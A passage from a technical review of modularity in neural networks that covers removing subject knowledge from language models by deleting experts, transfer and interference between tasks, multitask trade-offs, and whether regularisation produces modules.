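| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |

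According to the paper's summary, deleting the experts from Qwen3.5 changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points, but the model had already lost 2.3 points during preparation. Over the whole procedure, it lost 5.2 points compared with the original model, and its error rate rose by 30%. The other two models lost 4.0 and 5.6 points.

Most of the loss was again in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. Intern-S2's final score on these subjects was 68.2%, compared with 85.8% when the original model was scrambled without moving anything. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by only one point. The models that had cybersecurity removed instead lost between 0.9 and 2.4 points on MMLU. But Gemma 4's score on GSM8K fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, and there is no obvious link between cybersecurity and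 school mathematics that would explain this.

More training recovered some of the performance but undid some of the separation. The new experts were put back for 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, then deleted again. Qwen3.5 then trailed an equally fine-tuned original by 3.5 points on MMLU, down from 5.2, and Gemma 4's mathematics score returned to 69.9%. However, Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous biology knowledge, rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

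Moving knowledge out of a trained model also isolates it much less completely than keeping it out from the start. Deleting the new experts without the scrambling step removed only 16% to 35% of the original models' margin over guessing on WMDP-Bio. But after the rest of Qwen3.5 was scrambled, putting the new experts back raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The new experts therefore held nearly everything needed for the test, while the old ones still held much of the same knowledge, so the training rule had copied the knowledge more than moved it.

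### Without a shared core

All these methods leave most of the model open to every subject. Roland and colleagues also tried an older design, DEMix, which gives each subject its own expert of equal size and has no core that is always active. They trained it on simple children's stories, treating four of the 48 story types as separate subjects.

DEMix only matched an ordinary model that was 25% of the way through training on the main body of stories, and one that was 18% of the way through on the separated story types. The method Roland and colleagues developed reached 94% and 95%, with no more active parameters than the ordinary model. They attribute DEMix's poor results to duplication, because each expert has to relearn basic language from its own small share of the data. This is convincing for the four separated types, each of which had only a few per cent of the stories, but it can't explain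 the poor result on the main body, whose expert saw the other 44 types. That expert probably had too few units, because it was the same size as the experts that each handled a single type.

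## Complete separation and transfer between two tasks

A general argument predicts that a design without a common core, such as DEMix, will learn slowly:

1. Related tasks need some of the same features.
2. A network that shares these features learns them from the examples of both tasks.
3. Two completely separate modules each learn only from their own task's examples.
4. Complete separation therefore loses whatever one task could have gained from the other.

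Each premise has limits. Tasks that look related to a person may need different features inside a network, and a shared network may learn each task separately and reuse nothing. The third premise holds only for complete separation, and most of the modular networks so far had shared layers before or after the modules. Even when all three premises hold, the loss may be small if examples are plentiful. But the loss can matter, since a language model trained without biology articles was also worse at medicine and chemistry.

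The argument against sharing is that it causes interference. Training on a second task can overwrite features that the first task relies on, and a network doing both tasks at once can mix up their signals. Separate modules avoid both problems.

### Plants on a dial

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) measured both transfer and interference in one experiment. They taught people and small neural networks where to find six imaginary plants on a circular dial. Each plant had a summer position and a winter position, and the angle between the two was the same for every plant (120° clockwise, for example). Learners saw the correct summer position before they gave the winter one, so any learner who knew the angle could work out the winter position.

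After learning these plants (task A), the learners moved on to six new ones (task B). The rule stayed the same in the Same condition, shifted by 30° in the Near condition, and shifted by 180° in the Far condition. The learners then returned to the task A plants, without feedback on the winter positions.

Accuracy is 1 minus the error divided by 180°, so random guesses average 0.5. Transfer is the winter accuracy on the first round of task B minus the winter accuracy on the last round of task A. A learner who has mastered task A and applies its rule to the new plants scores 0 in Same, −0.17 in Near (30/180) and −1 in Far. One who instead guesses at random when task B starts scores about −0.5 in all three.

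Interference is the probability of using task B's rule on the return to task A. Holton and colleagues estimated it by fitting two bell-shaped curves to the learner's answers, one centred on each rule. They did not measure it in the Same condition, where the two rules are identical.

Their main networks were linear, with two layers and small initial weights. The table shows their approximate scores. The transfer values for Same and Far are calculated from the reported differences between conditions. The middle column gives the expected score for a separate module that starts task B untrained.

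| Condition | Transfer, shared network | Transfer, untrained module | Interference, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | −0.03 | −0.5 | not measured |
| Near | −0.17 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Far | −0.97 | −0.5 | 0 |

The shared networks applied the old rule to task B almost perfectly. Complete separation would have lowered accuracy on the first round of task B by about 0.47 in Same and 0.33 in Near, but raised it by 0.47 in Far, where the old rule gives the worst possible answer. All the networks eventually learned task B almost perfectly, so these differences are in early performance rather than final loss.

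### Why the opposite rule did no harm

A little geometry explains why the networks forgot the old rule in Near and kept it in Far. The correct output for a plant consists of its summer coordinates, s, and its winter coordinates, Rs, where R is a rotation by the angle of the rule. Every correct output in task A therefore has the form (s, Rs), and together these outputs form a plane in a four-dimensional space. If task B has the opposite rule, its outputs have the form (t, −Rt). The dot product of an output from each task is

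s·t − Rs·Rt = 0

because rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. The two planes are perpendicular. In general, rules that differ by an angle δ give planes that differ by δ/2, which is 15° in Near and 90° in Far.

In Near, the networks reused the directions they had built for task A and adjusted them to the new rule, which also changed their answers for the old plants. In Far, the old directions were useless for task B, so the networks built new ones and left the old ones intact. Holton and colleagues found this pattern in the hidden layer, where the angle between the two tasks' activity was 0° in Same and Near and 90° in Far, and the number of dimensions in use doubled only in Far.

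An opposite rule is therefore a special case. A shift of 90° would put the planes at 45° to each other, so the lack of interference in Far can't be generalized to all dissimilar tasks. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a similar pattern in another experiment, where a network showed interference when the two tasks had similar but not identical dimensions.

### Two isolated modules

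Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, used the same experiment to compare a shared network with a separated one. The shared network had 50 recurrent units. The separated one had two unconnected modules of 25 units, and each module received only the plants from its own task. Both kinds trained on 305 schedules taken from Holton and colleagues' participants.

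Korte and colleagues also multiplied the initial weights by a factor γ of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2. With large initial weights, a network starts with a different random response to each input and can learn a task without changing those responses much, which is called the lazy regime. Small initial weights lead to the rich regime, in which almost all of the network's internal structure comes from training and tends to consist of a few directions that many inputs share. This regime allows more transfer and more interference.

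With large initial weights, the two kinds of network performed much alike in every condition. With small ones, the results depended on how similar the tasks were:

- In Same, the shared network did about as well as the modules.
- In Near, the shared network's transfer became less stable, and its interference was much higher than that of the modules.
- In Far, the shared network had its worst transfer. Its interference was also high, and its accuracy on the return to task A fell the most.

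Transfer between tasks was low in the modules and changed little between conditions, as expected if each task is learned from scratch. Interference was also low in every condition. Separation therefore helped mainly when the tasks differed and the initial weights were small.

An earlier version of the paper, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), describes the shared network's interference as highest in Near, although accuracy fell most in Far. Both findings can hold because using the wrong rule lowers accuracy by only 0.17 in Near but by 1 in Far. A network that used the wrong rule every time in Near and a quarter of the time in Far would lose 0.17 in Near and 0.25 in Far.

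The shared network's interference in Far is harder to explain, since Holton and colleagues' networks had none. The geometric argument applies most directly to networks without nonlinear functions. Korte and colleagues used tanh units, which may have let the two tasks interfere with each other. But Holton and colleagues found the same main effects in ReLU networks, so nonlinearity alone does not fully explain the interference.

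In the Same condition, where the old rule is most useful, the shared network's advantage was also smaller than expected from the transfer argument. Korte and colleagues describe the two kinds of network as comparable there.

### How separate the modules were

Korte and colleagues suggest that sharing an output layer forced the two modules to coordinate, but by the paper's own description this layer hardly connects them. The idle module receives no input, has no biases and starts every trial at zero, so all its units stay at zero. The training algorithm doesn't change the weights leading out of such units. Learning task B can therefore change only four of the parameters that task A uses, the biases of the four outputs. The experiment is close to a test of complete separation, and the low interference between the modules follows almost directly from the design.

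The same reasoning casts doubt on another finding. Korte and colleagues report that, in the modular network, the directions used for the two tasks overlapped in Same, partly separated in Near and separated more strongly in Far. But if each task activates only its own module, the directions must be perpendicular in every condition. The main text describes grouping the inputs by feature, but the appendix describes grouping them by task, so the reported angles may not compare the two tasks.

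The modular network also had half as many weights between recurrent units as the shared one (1,250 instead of 2,500) and used only 25 units for each task. This should have hurt the modular network, so extra capacity can't explain its lower interference. Korte and colleagues varied the size of the modules from 6 to 50 units, with shared networks about twice as wide, and found the same pattern at every size. Widening the shared network to 100 units did not remove its disadvantage.

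The modules kept their advantage when up to half of the possible connections between them were present, so complete isolation wasn't necessary either. When both modules received all the inputs, the advantage shrank, even though the recurrent units remained separate. Much of the protection therefore came from assigning each task to a module in advance. The people and networks in Holton and colleagues' experiment didn't have that help, because nothing told them that the task had changed.

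### Lumpers and splitters

The people in the experiment behaved like the networks, though less consistently. They transferred better in Same and Near than in Far, and when they returned to task A, they were more likely to use the wrong rule in Near than in Far.

People in the Near condition fell into two groups. Holton and colleagues call the 38 who switched to task B's rule "lumpers" and the 42 who went back to the old rule "splitters". The table compares both groups with shared networks trained in the same condition.

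| Measure in Near | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks, small initial weights | Networks, large initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy on a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Interference was 1 in the networks with small initial weights and 0.2 in those with large ones. Among people, the lumpers were better at applying a rule to new plants and the splitters were better at remembering individual positions, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. The link between transfer and interference in people is only a correlation. In the networks, Holton and colleagues changed the initial weights, which is stronger evidence that the same choice of representation affects both.

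The networks with large initial weights had no modules, yet they avoided most of the interference and lost most of the transfer. Their transfer score of −0.43 is close to the −0.5 of a network that starts from scratch. They also did little better than guessing on the plant without winter feedback, so they had hardly learned a general rule even within task A. Separate modules with small initial weights can avoid this failure to generalize, since each can still learn the rule of its own task.

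### Learning quickly or doing two things at once

Interference can also arise when a network performs two tasks at once. Suppose one task is to name a colour, another is to point according to the colour, and a third is to point according to a shape. If both colour tasks use the same internal representation of colour, naming the colour also activates the pathway to pointing. The network then can't name the colour while pointing according to the shape without the colour and shape signals interfering. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* finds that even modest sharing of representations strongly limits how many tasks a network can perform at once.

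Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, calculated what avoiding these collisions costs in learning time. Their simplified network has M kinds of input and M kinds of response, and each pairing is a task. With full sharing, all M tasks that use the same kind of input share one set of hidden units. With Q separate groups of hidden units, the network can do up to Q tasks at once, but fewer tasks share each set of weights. The number of training steps, t, then follows

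t² ∝ Q/M

A network with M = 9 therefore takes three times as long to learn when every task has its own hidden units (Q = 9) as it does with full sharing (Q = 1).

A network with a single weight in each layer shows where the square root comes from. Let a be an input weight shared by M tasks and b the output weight of each task, and suppose the correct value of the product ab is s. Gradient training changes the weights at the rates

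da/dt = M b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is now continuous time. The shared weight receives M times as many error signals. These equations keep a² − Mb² constant, so if both weights start near zero, a stays close to √M × b. The product p = ab then grows at the rate

dp/dt = 2√M × p(s − p)

which is √M times the rate for a single task. The gain is less than M-fold because the output weights still have to learn from one task each.

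Here, separation slows training but does not reduce final accuracy, because both kinds of network eventually reach the same solution. In simulations of nonlinear networks with nine tasks, Musslick and colleagues made sharing more or less likely by giving related tasks similar or different initial weights. More sharing sped up learning but worsened performance on two tasks at once. When the tasks had fewer input features in common, sharing sped up learning less but still harmed simultaneous performance. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) notes that this early work used shallow networks and simple tasks.

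*On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, a later manuscript by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, found that training networks to perform tasks simultaneously makes their representations of those tasks more separate. When networks practised one task at a time, the hidden activity for tasks with the same kind of input had an average correlation of 0.77. It fell to 0.34 when 80% of the training examples required three tasks at once with conflicting responses. These networks became better at simultaneous tasks but took longer to learn the individual ones. Practising one task at a time does not create this pressure to separate representations, which fits the tendency of ordinary training to mix them.

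### When separate representations pay off

Whether the slower learning is worthwhile depends on how long the network will be in use. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, modelled a learner that chooses between shared and separate representations to earn as much reward as possible. On each trial it faces α tasks. With separate representations it does them all at once and earns 1 for each correct answer. With shared ones it does them in sequence and loses C on the second task, 2C on the third and so on. The two choices are equally good when

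C = 2E[α] × (1 − S/B) / E[α(α − 1)]

where E stands for an average over trials, and S and B are the total success rates over the whole period with separate and shared representations. If C is higher than this value, separate representations are better.

In the paper's main example, 70% of trials have one task, and two, three and four tasks each make up 10%. The formula then reduces to C = 1.6 × (1 − S/B). If the shared representation takes 200 trials to become reliable and the separate one takes 400, S/B is about 600/800 over 1,000 trials, so separation is worthwhile only if C is above 0.4. Over 10,000 trials, the threshold falls to about 0.03. If the learner also values early rewards more than late ones, the threshold rises to about 0.75 in one of Sagiv and colleagues' examples with 1,000 trials.

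Slow learning therefore matters less for a network that will be used for a long time. But Sagiv and colleagues assumed the two learning curves instead of measuring them, and assumed that both representations end up equally accurate. If data are too scarce for separate modules to catch up, they will remain less accurate however long the network is used.

### Joint training on images

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tested how the gain from sharing varies with network size and data. They used five tasks on photographs of building interiors: labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating the direction each surface faces (surface normals), finding keypoints, and finding edges. They trained one network on each pair of tasks and compared it with two separate networks that each used half as much computation per image.

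Each pair gives two results, one per task, so each setting has 20 results. The table shows how much better the joint networks did than the separate ones. Standley and colleagues report the means, and the medians follow from their individual results.

| Network | Training images | Mean gain | Median gain | Results better with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.9 million | −1.15% | +1.37% | 11 of 20 |
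| Large | 3.9 million | +13.54% | +1.45% | 12 of 20 |
| Large | 0.2 million | +2.6% | −3.21% | 8 of 20 |

The mean gain from sharing is much higher for larger networks, but this is due to a few very large gains, and the medians hardly differ. In the large network, edge detection improved by at least 25% whichever task it was paired with, which may reflect a weak separate edge network more than transfer. The large network was deeper as well as wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

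With 5% of the images, most results were worse with sharing, although the transfer argument implies that sharing should help most when examples are scarce. One likely reason is that every image had labels for all five tasks, so a joint network was trained on more labels per image than a separate one, but no more images. The argument should apply better when each task has its own examples, as with different subjects in a language model.

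Transfer also ran mostly in one direction. In the small network, training with surface normals improved every other task, by 6.2% on average, but performance on normals fell by 4.8%. How related two tasks seemed was a poor predictor of whether training them together would help. An earlier study, which trained a network on one task and then adapted it to another, found the strongest links between depth and surface normals, but training the two together in the small network lowered their average performance by 0.5%.

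Extra capacity could more than make up for the lost sharing. In the small setting, one network trained on all five tasks did only 0.3% better than five separate networks with a fifth of the computation each, and 19% worse than five separate full-size networks. With 3.9 million images and five times the total computation, the full-size networks had enough data and capacity to learn the features they needed.

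Partial sharing usually worked better than complete separation or complete sharing. Standley and colleagues searched for the best set of networks at each level of total computation. In the small setting, with enough computation for five full-size networks, the best set they found had three networks trained on three tasks each and two trained on a single task each. The jointly trained networks gave the best results for object labels, depth and edges, while surface normals and keypoints did best when trained alone.

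## Tasks whose parts are known in advance

Separating tasks that have nothing in common loses no transfer between them. If the designer also knows which inputs and outputs belong to which task, they can give each task its own module from the start. This avoids the need for a penalty that might shrink useful weights, as the wiring-length penalty may have done for the formula with independent parts. Separation is most likely to preserve performance under these conditions, and it may even improve performance on new data.

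### Why matching modules need fewer examples

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy et al., 2024) presents a theory of how many training examples a network needs. The theory predicts that for an ordinary network, this number grows exponentially with the input's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. It also predicts that the number doesn't depend on intrinsic dimension when a modular network is trained on a modular task.

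Suppose 10 well-spaced examples are enough to learn a smooth function of one variable. A general function of four variables then needs about 10⁴ examples, because examples from one region are little help in predicting its values far away. If the function is a sum of four one-variable functions, and the network has a module for each, it doesn't need examples of every combination of inputs, because each example helps to train all four modules.

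The theory assumes that the correct answer is a sum of parts, each of which depends on only a few directions in the input, and that the network's modules match those parts. It also treats the network's output as linear in its adjustable parameters. This simplification makes it possible to calculate the expected error but leaves out much of how real networks learn features.

The number of training examples needed can depend on the number of modules even when it doesn't depend on the input's dimension. If each of eight modules has 10 parameters and the training data give only the sum of the modules' outputs, there are 80 unknowns and each example supplies one equation, so at least 80 examples are needed. That is still far fewer than the 10⁸ that a general function of eight variables would need.

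Boopathy and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. In one, the correct answer was a sum of sine waves running in different directions through the input space. In the other, Compositional CIFAR-10, each input combined several CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network had to classify all of them. Four photographs have 10,000 possible class combinations, but a module that handles one photograph has to distinguish only ten classes.

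On the sine task, a modular network with random initial weights did worse than an ordinary network, presumably because its modules started with the wrong input directions and training didn't correct them. Boopathy and colleagues developed a learning rule that uses the training data to find suitable directions for the modules. With this rule, modular networks generalised better, including on inputs unlike those in training.

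### What partial knowledge is worth

Qian and colleagues estimated how much data a network needs to discover the parts for itself. In their task, each of D outputs depends on one of D inputs. To find this out, a network has to establish that changing x₂ leaves y₁ unchanged, and likewise for every other mismatched pair. It can do so only by comparing examples that lie close together, and it needs at least D of them, because each comparison gives one equation about D slopes. If every input varies over a range of length L, and "close together" means within a cube of side a, then a share (a/L)^D of the examples falls inside any one cube. The number of examples needed is therefore about

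N ≈ βD × (L/a)^D

where β is greater than 1 and allows for the curvature of the functions. In their experiments, the amount of data at which modules appeared did grow exponentially with D. The hidden layers grew in proportion to D, so extra width didn't remove the need for data.

A learner that knows the structure needs only about m examples, where m is the number required for a single input. Without that knowledge, it needs on the order of D × m^D. The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how many examples a learner with partial knowledge needs. The table assumes four inputs, m = 10 and examples that include all four outputs, and it ignores constant factors.

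| What the designer builds in | Inputs per module | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 40,000 |
| Two modules, each with the right pair of inputs | 2 | 200 |
| One module per input | 1 | 10 |

By this estimate, even a coarse division saves most of the data.

Separating inputs that a task needs to combine causes an error that no amount of data can remove, whereas merging modules that could have been separate increases the amount of data needed. Qian and colleagues also trained networks on tasks in which two of the four channels had to mix, either before or after the nonlinear functions. Under their penalty on weighted activity, the first layer formed three modules and the later layers four when the mixing came early. When it came late, the network kept four modules until the last layer, where it mixed two of them. A network wired as four separate channels throughout could do neither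 task, because two of the outputs need two inputs each.

It also helps to know which parts of a task are the same. Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, varied how much of a task's structure they built into a network. Their networks ranged from dense ones, with none of that structure, to hierarchies of modules that used the same module wherever the task repeated a function. Reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalisation, and allowed modular networks to excel when data were scarce.

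This is probably because a reused module, like a feature shared between tasks, learns from more data than separate copies would. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend not to reuse modules, however. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) trained networks to perform two additions with separate inputs and outputs, and found that they generally learned addition twice, in different weights. Sharing depended mostly on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs, and much less on whether they required the same calculation.

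Patil and colleagues' result is therefore partly evidence for sharing. Their most informed networks keep different functions apart but pool the data for identical ones, and separating everything by task would prevent that pooling.

Modules that match a task's parts can also shorten training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of 200 units that learned to return x² and y² from x and y. Only about ten of the 1,000 training examples contained a nonzero y. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn its second square as its first. Splitting the network into two unconnected halves sped up training.

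A plausible explanation is that the training algorithm, Adam, divides each weight's updates by the typical size of that weight's recent error signals. While the network is still learning x², large errors on x² make this divisor large for the shared weights, so the weak signal from y² hardly moves them. When the network is split into separate halves, the weights in the y² half respond only to errors on y².

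### Does regularisation work by creating modules?

Regularisation means changing training to discourage a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Examples include L1 penalties, penalties on squared weights and dropout. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that describes itself as exploratory, argues that these methods improve performance on new data by making networks more modular.

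Its title contains two causal claims: that regularisation makes networks modular, and that modular networks generalise better. Even if both are true, regularisation might improve generalisation in some other way, so the argument also needs evidence that the improvement comes from modularity.

Whether regularisation produces modules depends on the method. Qian and colleagues found that penalising squared weights did not produce them, even on a task with four independent parts. In a small linear network, an L1 penalty removed many connections but did not arrange the rest into modules. By contrast, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* applied L1 training to the network that learned five arithmetic rules, and extracted parts that included both task-selective and shared weights. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) pruned units and connections during training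 and recovered the known parts of many Boolean functions and of two tasks based on MNIST digits.

Dropout produced modules in Qian and colleagues' network when each unit had a 5% chance of being switched off. Switching off a unit with activity h changes its output by −h, so the average squared disturbance is 0.05h². Like the noise in their main experiments, this disturbance is larger for more active units. A network that mixes its inputs has to cancel the effects of the irrelevant ones on each output, and switching off units disrupts that cancellation. A modular network avoids this error because each output depends only on its own input.

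The LessWrong post explains the effect of dropout differently. It argues that unreliable units force a network to become redundant, and that redundant systems have to be modular. But as its author concedes in the comments, a network could also tolerate unreliable units by connecting each unit to more of the units before it, which would make the network less modular.

The claim that modularity improves generalisation has better support, provided that the modules match the task. Besides the results of Boopathy and colleagues and of Patil and colleagues, Qian and colleagues tested networks with built-in modules on functions of the form

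f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

These networks generalised well beyond their training data. A network trained on large values of x₁ and large values of x₂, but never both together, can still process each one correctly and add the results. Its output will be correct as long as it has also learned the outer function χ over the range of the new sums.

*Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (2023) uses a similar test for modular and ordinary networks, training them on some combinations of hidden modules and testing them on other combinations. The post's own evidence comes from evolution experiments in which modular networks adapted faster when their goal changed. Adapting to a new goal after more training is a different ability from getting new examples of the same task right.

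None of these experiments shows that a penalty will find the right modules. Boopathy and colleagues needed a special rule to find them, and Patil and colleagues supplied the structure themselves. The AI news site Synced (2022) reported similar difficulties in its summary of *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, a comparison of common modular designs by researchers at Mila and the Université de Montréal. The comparison found that modularity helped, but the existing systems that had to learn how to use their modules fell short of what was possible.

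The learning rule of Boopathy and colleagues may succeed with limited data because it fixes the network's form in advance as a sum of parts. Finding a direction in a D-dimensional input means fitting about D numbers per module, which need not take exponentially many examples. Qian and colleagues' penalty makes modular solutions more likely but doesn't exclude any others, so data are needed to rule those out.

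The post's weakest claim is that regularisation helps because it produces modules. Penalising squared weights often improves performance on new data, but it produced no modules in Qian and colleagues' experiments, so at least one common regularisation method must help in some other way.

Qian and colleagues' test of robustness comes closest to linking all the steps. They trained networks with either the weighted-activity or the squared-weight penalty, on varying amounts of data, and added noise to the units' activity during testing. As the data increased, the networks with the weighted-activity penalty became more modular, and their loss fell below that of the other networks. This fits the idea that modules protect against noise. But Qian and colleagues derived the weighted-activity penalty from the error that such noise causes, so the penalty might have reduced that error even without modules.

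The post's argument also conflicts with when the modules appeared. Regularisation usually helps most when data are scarce, but in this task the modules appeared only when data were plentiful, so they can't explain a benefit that occurs with less data.

### More data and more overlap

By contrast, modules that a designer supplies help most when data are scarce, as Patil and colleagues found. An ordinary network can catch up as the data increase, to an extent that depends on how well the modules match the task.

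Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ + c × x₁x₂, where both inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. A modular network that has one module per input and adds their outputs can learn x₁ + x₂ but not the product. This leaves an average squared error of c²/9, however many examples it trains on. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that training on only N examples adds an error of 10/N to the modular network and 100/N to an ordinary one.

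If c is zero, the parts are independent and the modular network always has a tenth of the ordinary network's error, though the absolute difference shrinks from 0.09 at 1,000 examples to 0.0009 at 100,000. The ordinary network overtakes the modular one at 9,000 examples if c is 0.3, and at 2,250 if c is 0.6. Doubling the interaction between the parts therefore means the ordinary network needs only a quarter as many examples to overtake the modular one.

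Real subjects rarely divide as neatly as the terms of a formula. EMO is a language model that confines each document to a pool of experts, and its average gap to the standard model did not shrink between 130 billion and 1 trillion training tokens.

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) gives a condition for tasks that differ in the data they produce. It compares a single model with a set of separate models and a gating network that combines them. Suppose that the single model has to use the same probability distribution, q, for every task. Its average excess loss over the tasks is then

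(excess loss of q on the mixture of all tasks) + D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the tasks' distributions are. Even a perfect model of the mixture has an excess loss of D. The modular system is guaranteed to do better if the separate models' own errors are all smaller than D.

For two equally common tasks, D is zero if their distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they never produce the same data. If the distributions share a fraction s of their probability and don't otherwise overlap, D is (1 − s) × 0.69. With separate models whose errors are at most 0.1, the guarantee holds until the tasks overlap by about 86%. This fits Korte and colleagues' finding that separate modules helped mainly when tasks differed. However, an ordinary language model can often infer the subject from earlier text and adjust its predictions, so its extra error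 can be less than D.

Whether a penalty leads a network to separate the parts of a task also depends on which values occur together in the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) analyses the most efficient way to represent several variables when a network has to keep its activity low. The best representation gives each variable its own units if every pair of variables sometimes takes each of the four combinations of their highest and lowest values, even if the variables are strongly correlated. If one of these combinations never occurs, a representation whose units mix variables can be more efficient.
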